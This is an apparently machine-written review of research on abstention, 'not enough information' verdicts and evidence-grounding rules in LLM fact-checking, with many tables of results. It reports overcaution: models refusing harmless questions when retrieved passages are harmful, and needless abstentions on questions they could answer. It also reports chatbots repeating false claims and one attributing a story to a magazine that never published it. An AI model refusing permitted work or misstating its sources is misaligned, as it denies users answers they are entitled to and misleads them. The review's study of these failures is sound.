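*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examines how evidence affects abstention in question answering, defines a context as sufficient for a question if some plausible answer follows from it, whether or not that answer is true. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition with 93% accuracy on 115 human-labelled examples.

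Adding retrieved text made all three of the larger models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without retrieved text | Abstained with it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is justified, because the text contained the answer to many questions. When it didn't, the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained. They still answered 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training or filled in a missing step, and on yes-or-no questions they could guess.

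Abstaining whenever the context is insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small program to predict errors from the model's own confidence and a label for whether the context is sufficient. The system abstains when the predicted risk passes a threshold, which developers can set according to how serious an error would be, as in the rule above. Among the questions the models answered, the share they got right rose by 2% to 10%.

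When a fact-checker must judge claims by the supplied evidence, those lucky or remembered answers don't count as successes. The fact-checker also has less need to abstain when the evidence is inadequate, because it can answer NEI. The finding that still applies is that text on the right subject can make a model more willing to answer even when the text doesn't contain the answer.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, found the opposite effect. They first asked Qwen-2.5-7B factual questions repeatedly, without documents, to establish which ones it could answer. They then gave it ten documents that resembled the question but did not help answer it, or, in other tests, nine such documents and one useful one. The table shows how often the model said "I don't know" to questions it could have answered from memory. Zhou and colleagues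 call this over-refusal, though it is abstention in the sense used here.

| Extra training | No documents | Ten irrelevant documents | One useful document among ten |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | 35.5% | 0% |
| To say "I don't know" to questions it had got wrong | 10.5% | 67.8% | 6.6% |
| With irrelevant documents, to answer only if it knew the answer | 3.9% | 27.0% | 17.1% |
| With useful documents, to answer every time | 0% | 0% | 0% |

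When all the documents were irrelevant, the untrained model replied "I don't know" about as often to questions it could answer as to questions it couldn't. The published rates imply that it gave this reply to 54 of the 152 it could answer and 55 of the 148 it couldn't. Training it on its own mistakes roughly doubled the needless abstentions, meaning those on questions it could answer. The model in the last row had no needless abstentions because it never abstained.

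Training with irrelevant documents had mixed results. When all ten documents were irrelevant, the share of questions on which the model answered correctly or abstained properly rose from 29% to 62%. When one document was useful, that share fell from 86% to 79%, partly because the model now abstained on questions that the document answered. A verifier with similar training could learn to answer NEI even when one of its passages is enough to support or refute the claim.

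The two studies' opposite results don't contradict each other, because the models, prompts and documents were different. Claude and Gemini abstained very often without documents, and much of the text they then received was useful. Qwen hardly ever abstained without documents, and then received ten irrelevant ones. Qwen's abstentions could also be correct in fact-checking, where NEI is the right verdict if all ten passages are irrelevant.

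Irrelevant text also makes the cost rule less reliable, because the rule depends on accurate probabilities. Zhou and colleagues estimated confidence by asking a question 16 times and measuring how often the answers agreed. They evaluated the estimates with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, where 0 is perfect and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. On one set of English questions, a Llama model scored 0.127 without documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant ones and 0.026 when one was useful. So when a search has failed and abstaining matters most, a system that abstains below a fixed level of confidence will make more mistakes.

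### Refusals set off by the evidence

A model may also refuse a harmless request because of the passages it retrieves. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) paired questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. For example, a question about how doctors evaluate chest pain came with a fake medical certificate among its passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in the test set, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages rose.

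The models were instructed to use only the supplied passages. If those passages were all harmful and none answered the question, a model would have been correct to reply that the answer wasn't there. The language model that classified the replies was instructed to look for unwillingness to answer, but it may have counted some of these correct replies as refusals.

Fact-checkers often have to read harmful text, because a claim about a dangerous remedy or a violent threat may come with evidence that quotes it. Maskey and colleagues tested questions rather than claims, so their rates may not apply to verdicts. If a verifier does react the same way, it will leave out some of the claims that most need checking, and its average accuracy on the rest would not reveal the problem.

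### What readers believe when the checker is unsure

Abstaining can also harm readers, and developers need to estimate that harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 2,159 people in the United States. Participants saw 40 real political headlines, half of them true. Some also saw ChatGPT's assessment under each headline, some could choose to see it, some saw fact checks by people, and a control group saw neither. Separate groups then said whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it.

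ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5 without evidence, gave these assessments:

| Headlines | Judged true | Judged false | Unsure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 true | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false | 0 | 18 | 2 |

Seeing ChatGPT's assessments did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones. Human fact checks widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 percentage points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9.1 points compared with the control group, and willingness to share it rose by 9.8. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in the headline fell by 12.8 points.

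The results for false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about are uncertain because they come from only two headlines. The 95% confidence interval for the rise in belief runs from 1.7 to 16.4 points. People who chose to see the assessments believed those two headlines much more often than people who didn't, but they also believed more of the false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly rejected, so the pattern may only reflect who chose to look.

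The wording may have contributed. ChatGPT's unsure replies often began by granting that the event was possible and then added that it had no information, which a reader could take as mild support. Readers don't seem to have learned to treat "unsure" as a sign that a headline was true, although 13 of the 15 headlines that received it were. If they had, they should also have believed those 13 more often, and DeVerna and colleagues report no significant rise for them.

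These replies described the limits of the model's memory. The experiment didn't test NEI verdicts that show the passages and explain what is missing, which might affect readers differently. It does show that developers can't assume an unsure answer leaves people's beliefs unchanged.

### Fewer non-responses, more false answers

The largest series of figures on chatbots that decline to answer comes from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims. In each of its audits, analysts ask leading chatbots about ten false claims in the news. They label a reply a debunk if it refutes the claim, misinformation if it repeats the claim, and a non-response otherwise. MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* gives the results of the first audit, and NewsGuard's publications give the others.

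| Audit | False claim repeated | Non-response | Debunked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025 and attributes the increase in false answers to a "structural tradeoff". Chatbots had begun to search the web and stopped declining to answer, but they often relied on poor sources. Yet NewsGuard acknowledges in a press release (2025) that the combined share of false answers and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%.

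Which year was better depends on how bad a non-response is compared with a false answer. If a false answer has a penalty of 1 and a non-response has a penalty of a, the average penalty was 0.18 + 0.31a in August 2024 and 0.35 in August 2025. The two are equal at a ≈ 0.55, so the 2024 chatbots were better for someone who considers a non-response less than about half as bad as a false answer, and the 2025 chatbots were better otherwise.

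The July 2025 results weaken the idea of a fixed trade-off between non-responses and false answers. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports few non-responses and a rate of false answers close to August 2024's. The combined failure rate was 40% in June, 25% in July and 35% in August, so the choice of claims probably has a large effect on each month's result. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that companies gave chatbots web access and also made them decline fewer prompts. The audits can't separate the effects of these two changes.

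The non-response category in NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* combines outputs that this section separates, including both "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" and "I cannot provide an answer to this question". According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, some prompts imitate people who want to spread the falsehood. Refusing is a good response to such a prompt, but it would seem to count as a failure under the published scoring rule.

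Elsewhere, NewsGuard treats refusal as a success. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked voice assistants to read false claims aloud in the style of a radio report. ChatGPT Voice did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ declined every time.

Chatbots still give many false answers. In NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026), 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found in August that several models gave misinformation about false claims it had already published articles correcting.

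An experiment from July 2026 was more encouraging. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NewsGuard asked six chatbots with web access 30 questions about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions were worded as if the story were true. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The test used different questions and scoring from the regular audits and didn't include requests to write propaganda, so the results don't show that chatbots improved between January and July.

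NPR also looked at where in an answer the chatbots expressed doubt. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and NPR did not count the answer as a debunk. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. This answer also left the question unresolved, but it gave readers a specific reason to distrust the reported numbers.

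## Grounding requirements and whether they make verdicts trustworthy

A grounding requirement is a rule that a verdict counts only if a reader can trace it to the supplied evidence. Such a rule can make three different demands: the verifier must cite a passage, the passage must justify the verdict, and the verdict must depend on the passage.

| What the verifier does | Cites a passage | The passage justifies the verdict | The verdict depends on the passage |
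|---|---|---|---|
| Cites the pool's history, but would answer "supported" without it | Yes | No | No |
| Cites the pool's history, and would answer NEI without it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cites the council's survey, but would answer "supported" without it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cites the council's survey, and would answer NEI without it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can check that a quotation is real by searching the source for the quoted words. Checking whether the cited text settles the claim takes a person or a model that can judge this. To check whether the verdict depends on the passage, researchers have to remove the passage and run the verifier again.

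Write w for the cited text, E for everything the verifier read, V for the correct verdict and J for the verifier's own. The demands are then:

- w is part of E
- V(c, w) = J(c, E)
- J(c, E without w) = NEI, if nothing left in E settles the claim

The second condition is not enough because it considers only the cited text. On its own, the council's survey justifies "supported", but it does not if E also contains the note that the council handed out the survey forms at the swimming club's dinner. A careful check therefore also requires V(c, E) = J(c, E).

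*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives an example of a genuine source that doesn't justify the answer. Someone who has lost a federal case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A real rule sets a 30-day deadline, so a chatbot could cite it and answer yes. But a different rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party.

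The main argument for grounding is that readers can check the verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that even an accurate verdict does little for readers who can't trace it to its source. Grounding also makes errors easier to correct. If an outdated document causes a wrong verdict, an editor can replace the document. A verifier that relies on parametric knowledge may keep giving the outdated answer even after the document is replaced.

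The objection to grounding requirements is that each one adds another way for the system to withhold a correct verdict. For example, a verifier may have sufficient evidence but quote too little of it, and a strict rule then produces a false "not enough information" verdict.

### Quotations that cover only part of a claim

Models often quote too little to support the whole of a claim. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models 222 questions about four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. They told the models to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. A program checked whether each quotation appeared in the source, and a judge model then rated how much of the claim it supported. The table shows the results as percentages of each model's claims.

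| Model | Has a genuine quotation | At least partly supported by it | Fully supported by it | Fully supported by it or by other text the model read |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

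In one answer, Claude Opus 5 recommended counselling a patient about low-dose aspirin, started from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation supports the aspirin and the dose but includes nothing about when to start, so the judge counted the claim as only partially supported.

How sceptical the results look depends largely on the judge's instructions, which allowed a verdict of "fully supported" only if the quotations supported every point of the claim. If partial support also counted, Claude Opus 5's score would rise from 37% to 98% for the same answers. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and agreed closely with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.86 and 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the judge seems to have applied the strict standard as intended.

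A fact-checker that applied that standard and changed every verdict that failed it to NEI would withhold 414 of Claude Opus 5's 658 claims. For 316 of them, a model found the missing support in guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had already read. Asking for better quotations would discard fewer supportable claims. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require quotations for every point, most models gave better support, although a gap remained.

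All their questions had answers in the guidelines, so the experiment doesn't show how often models attach irrelevant quotations when no evidence exists. Zhang and colleagues also warn that readers often treat the presence of a citation as proof.

### Checking the whole claim

Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, measured a similar shortfall in fact-checking verdicts. They used a natural language inference classifier to calculate the share of "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim:

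justified share = "supported" verdicts whose cited text entails the claim / all "supported" verdicts

On one dataset with several retrieved documents per claim, Llama 3.1 8B judged 67% of claims correctly, but its justified share was only 30%. The 67% figure counts "refuted" and "not enough information" (NEI) as the same answer.

A fact-checker can justify its verdicts better by splitting a claim into who, what, when, where, why and how, then finding a quotation for each part. But the quotations can support every part without supporting the whole claim. For the claim that Larkby's council closed the pool in June, one passage might report that the council closed a library, another that the pool shut for repairs, and a third that a festival took place in June. Combining these details would match the claim, even though no passage describes the council closing the pool in June.

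Dey and Collomosse therefore added a second step, in which the model checks the quotations against the full claim and can change its verdict. These are the results on FEVER, with accuracy first and the justified share second, in per cent:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Parts checked separately | Parts, then the whole claim |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3 4B | 88.2 / 68.7 | 64.6 / 56.1 | 84.5 / 72.6 |
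| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.7 / 47.8 | 69.0 / 59.5 | 74.7 / 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.7 / 49.7 | 61.1 / 50.5 | 78.7 / 59.3 |

Checking the whole claim recovered much of the accuracy lost by splitting it. All three models still made more errors than with the ordinary prompt, but a larger share of their "supported" verdicts had quotations that justified them.

Another program can veto weak verdicts or restore well-supported ones. For Llama on the multi-document dataset, adding this program raised accuracy on test claims from 53% to 58% and the justified share from 68% to 82%. The ordinary prompt was more accurate, at 68%, but its justified share was only 29%. Dey and Collomosse argue that most of the accuracy lost relative to the ordinary prompt in such cases came from correct verdicts that lacked adequate justification, though they acknowledge that the vetoes also removed some genuine support.

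A verifier can also raise its justified share by rarely answering "supported". If it gives that answer only once, with a good quotation, it scores 100%. Dey and Collomosse therefore report accuracy alongside the justified share.

The classifier that measures justification is itself strict. On FEVER and SciFact with the ordinary prompt, it accepted the cited text for 58.5% of correct "supported" verdicts and 8.2% of incorrect ones. About 88% of these verdicts were correct, so the measured justified share is

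0.585 × 0.88 + 0.082 × 0.12 ≈ 0.52

The models had the annotators' evidence for all these claims, so much of the difference between 88% and 52% may come from quotations that were too short, as in the clinical study, or from classifier errors.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a quotation can seem to support the claim until a reader sees its context. Dey and Collomosse call such a quotation an "undercutter". Testing the quotation alone can't detect this, just as someone who reads only the Larkby survey can't see the problem with the dinner.

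### Four rules that can overturn a verdict

The study by Pavlíček and colleagues that introduced the Acme example provides the most detailed evidence on how grounding rules affect NEI. They tested 100 claims from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0 (a successor with claims written to be difficult) and 100 from AVeriTeC, using Qwen 3.5 9B as the judge. At first, the system searched only small collections of the annotators' own evidence. A single search put all the annotated evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any, so most remaining errors came from later steps.

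The judge gives a verdict, but it also marks which way each passage points, rates its confidence and reports how much of the claim the evidence covers. A program then applies four rules and changes the verdict to NEI if any of them fails:

- Stance: a decisive verdict needs at least one passage that the judge marked as pointing the same way, with a confidence of 0.6 or more.
- Coverage: for "supported", the judge must report that the evidence covers the claim's assertions.
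- Conflict: if the judge marks passages on both sides, its verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
- Attribution: if a claim contains an expression such as "said" or "according to", a second model call must confirm that the cited passages establish the speaker, the statement and its time.

The first three rules check whether the judge's reply is consistent and complete, but not whether the judge understood the passages. None of the four rules checks whether the verdict depends on the evidence.

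One FEVER claim is that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The system found a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge's reasoning and stance label both treated the sentence as refuting the claim, but its verdict was "supported". Because no passage was marked as supporting, the stance rule changed the verdict to NEI. The rule caught a real inconsistency, but it could only change the verdict to NEI, which was also wrong.

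The rules changed 24 verdicts in all:

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Correct verdict lost | Wrong verdict corrected | Wrong before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

On AVeriTeC, the rules reduced the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65. They added one correct verdict on FEVER and made no net difference on FEVER 2.0. Variation between runs can't explain the loss on AVeriTeC, because both counts come from the same run, before and after the rules were applied. A second run with identical input did change 20 of the 293 verdicts. Each of the other 15 versions of the system in the main comparison also lost at least six correct AVeriTeC verdicts under the rules.

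The attribution rule caused most of the harm, partly because it relied on a word list. A claim that the first coronavirus case in Milwaukee County "had been declared" by a certain date triggered the rule, although it doesn't attribute a statement to anyone. The claim "35% of revenue goes to states" also triggered it, because the rule treated "states" as a verb. In both cases the rule overturned a correct refutation.

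The drop in accuracy may overstate the harm to users, since 14 of the 24 verdicts the rules changed were already wrong. Suppose a wrong NEI does b units of harm and any other wrong verdict does 1. The 24 verdicts do 14 units of harm before the rules and 19b after them, so the rules reduce total harm if b is below about 0.74, or below 0.6 on AVeriTeC alone. Someone who considers a false NEI half as bad as a false "supported" could therefore keep the rules despite the lower accuracy. That estimate of b should account for the effect on readers, who may not treat an unsure answer as neutral.

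Better rules could avoid some of this trade-off. In five cases like the Labor Day claim, a rule that took the verdict from the judge's own assessment of the passages would have been right every time.

### Why 34 decisive claims ended as NEI

Of the 215 claims with a supported or refuted label, 34 ended as NEI. The packet contained all the annotated evidence for 33 of them, so missing reference evidence doesn't explain those errors. The judge answered NEI on 15 of these 33, and the rules changed the other 18 to NEI. The judge's original verdict was correct in only 10 of those 18.

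Pavlíček and colleagues used Claude to sort the 15 cases in which the judge had answered NEI:

| Step that the judge declined to take | Claims | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Inferring a verdict from a different stated property | 5 | Evidence that a film is science fiction did not refute the claim that it is horror |
| Accepting an unusual paraphrase | 2 | "Started living" for a person's birth |
| Treating an unreliable origin as refutation | 4 | The claim came from a satirical site |
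| Doing arithmetic or making an evaluation | 4 | Working out a percentage from two counts |

They didn't have people check these categories independently, but the examples suggest that some of the 15 verdicts are more mistaken than others. A judge that can't work out a percentage has missed something the evidence establishes. But a film can be both science fiction and horror, so the judge had a reasonable basis for answering NEI in that case. A satirical article refutes a claim only if it is the claim's real source, a link that Glockner and colleagues call a source guarantee. Some of the 15 verdicts therefore reflect a stricter standard of proof than the annotators used, and developers could change that standard in the prompt.

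Pavlíček and colleagues also gave ten judges identical packets for the 293 claims, using an earlier prompt and no attribution rule. Depending on the judge, between 17 (8%) and 82 (38%) of the 215 decisive claims ended as NEI. The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model had the fewest, and two larger Qwen models had 37 and 28. Across all ten judges, the rules produced 85 of the 476 NEI verdicts on these claims, and the judges produced the other 391.

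The effect of the rules varied widely between models. They added four correct verdicts for the small Qwen model but removed 15 for Muse Glimmer 30B, mostly because that model often reported too little coverage for its "supported" verdicts. A coverage rule can thus penalise a model for how it reports coverage, even when its verdict is right. Eight of the ten judges showed the mismatch from the Labor Day case at least once, giving a decisive verdict that contradicted all their own confident assessments of the passages.

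The NEI verdicts clustered on certain claims. On 26 claims, at least seven judges' results ended as NEI, while on 76 others none did. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether these packets contained enough evidence. NEI may have been right on some of the 26 claims, so the range of 8% to 38% isn't a reliable measure of sceptical bias.

### The same rules with all of Wikipedia

When Pavlíček and colleagues let a system with strict grounding rules search all of Wikipedia, it made many unwarranted decisive verdicts, though such rules might be expected to keep these rare. The table shows the number of correct verdicts.

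| Claims | Small collection | All of Wikipedia |
|---|---:|---:|
| FEVER, decisive (66) | 57 | 56 |
| FEVER, NEI (34) | 24 | 6 |
| FEVER 2.0, decisive (62) | 44 | 45 |
| FEVER 2.0, NEI (31) | 25 | 8 |

Almost all of the loss was on NEI claims. With the small collections, 39 of these 65 claims were easy because the collection held nothing about their subject, and the system got only one of them wrong. For the other 26, it could find evidence about a similar claim, and it got 15 wrong. When it searched all of Wikipedia, the system found related evidence for many more claims, and the judge often treated that evidence as sufficient.

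The rules did little to prevent decisive verdicts on NEI claims, correcting five across the two datasets and letting 48 others through. A judge that mistakes a related passage for support will also mark the passage as supporting, so its verdict passes the stance rule. The rules can therefore accept an unwarranted verdict when the judge's errors are consistent, and they can also block a correct verdict if the reply is inconsistent.

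Some of the 48 verdicts may be right, because FEVER's annotators missed some usable evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the passages justified these verdicts, so the lower agreement with the NEI labels does not establish how many of the new verdicts were unwarranted.

On AVeriTeC, accuracy fell from 65% to 36% when the system searched the archived web pages instead of the annotators' answers. Only six claims had a packet with text from every page the annotators had cited, and even that text might have come from the wrong part of the page. With the rules, the system still lost 14 correct AVeriTeC verdicts and corrected only one wrong verdict.

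More searching did not solve either problem. Pavlíček and colleagues tried programs that generate follow-up questions and an agent that chooses its own searches, but none recovered the lost accuracy. On 714 new claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, the agent used almost nine model calls per claim and got 54.2% right, compared with 55.7% for a single search. It labelled more of the NEI claims correctly (90 of 238, against 67) but fewer of the supported or refuted claims. It also put complete annotated evidence in the packet less often, so it seems to have become more cautious without finding better evidence.

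### Removing the passages that a verdict cites

None of these checks shows whether a verdict depends on its evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* introduces a test for this called Fact-Ablated Evaluation. The model gives a verdict and lists the sentences it used. A program then deletes those sentences and prompts the model again, for four rounds of deletions in total. All the claims are labelled supported or refuted, so a model that depends on the evidence should switch to NEI once that evidence is gone.

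The table shows the percentage of FEVER verdicts that still matched the original label. The figures after deletion are calculated from the published scores.

| Verifier | All evidence | After one deletion | After four deletions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o mini | 87 | 39 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81 | 20 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83 | 27 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 47 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 96 | 86 | 86 |
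| Llama 3.1 8B, REAL training | 96 | 1 | 0 |

The study attributes the plateau of surviving verdicts to parametric knowledge. This is plausible for untuned Llama and GPT-4o mini on FEVER, whose claims concern facts found in Wikipedia. But a model may also keep its verdict after the first deletion because a remaining sentence settles the claim. The plateau varies greatly between models and datasets. On SciFact, all four untuned models lost at least 93% of their initially correct verdicts by the fourth deletion.

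The researchers left out claims labelled NEI, so the version of Llama given ordinary fine-tuning trained only on examples labelled "supported" or "refuted". It may have kept giving those answers because it had learned that NEI was never correct. Its 86% therefore doesn't show that it remembered the facts.

REAL, which also trains the model on claims whose evidence has been deleted, nearly eliminated the verdicts that persisted after deletion. It also worked on three datasets outside its training data, where no correct verdicts remained by the fourth deletion.

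This dependence may have reduced accuracy. The researchers also trained Llama with the same improved evidence annotations but without the deleted-evidence examples. Adding those examples lowered initial accuracy slightly on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID, a dataset of COVID-19 claims, and from 84.8% to 74.9% on Climate-FEVER. All the test claims had decisive labels, so the additional errors were either NEI or the opposite verdict, but the study doesn't separate the two. Some of the loss may be sceptical bias, and some may come from lucky guesses that the more cautious model no longer made. REAL still did better on Climate-FEVER than the untuned models, which scored between 49% and 69%.

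Fact-Ablated Evaluation also can't show whether the original passage justified the verdict. A verifier that always answers "supported" when a passage mentions Larkby's pool, and NEI when no passage does, would pass the deletion test. Testing it on NEI claims with related evidence, as Qiu and colleagues do in their work on balanced training, would expose the fault.

### Evidence that includes the answer

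Better evidence can improve verdicts much more than additional rules can. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to reproduce PolitiFact's ratings of 6,137 claims, choosing from its six ratings or "not enough information" (NEI). They tested the models with and without summaries of PolitiFact's articles, and some with web search.

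| Model | Macro-F1 without summaries | With six summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o with web search | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* presents this as evidence that access to good information matters more than smarter models. DeVerna and colleagues similarly conclude that models are limited mainly by a lack of the right information, not by how they reason about it.

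The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's own verdict. The search program ranked the matching summary in the top six for 98% of claims, so a model could do well by finding that summary and copying its verdict, without weighing any evidence. To test reasoning, researchers would have to remove the verdicts and any sentences that give them away.

The models still answered NEI too often. DeVerna and colleagues report that models given summaries rated about 90% of claims, although the matching summary was present for about 97%. At least 7% of claims therefore got NEI, or no usable rating, even though the correct rating was in the prompt. The models were also poor at recognising the few cases where the matching summary was missing.

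The prompt may have contributed to the second problem by telling models to answer NEI if the summaries were "not relevant" to the claim. A summary about a similar statement by the same politician is relevant but may not settle the claim, so a model could follow this instruction and still give an unwarranted decisive verdict. An instruction to answer NEI unless the summaries are sufficient would set a different threshold.

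Copying a verdict from professional fact-checkers can still be useful when an old claim returns, because the reader gets their judgment and can open their article. It can't help with a new claim that no fact-checker has examined, and DeVerna and colleagues caution that performance on breaking news may be worse.
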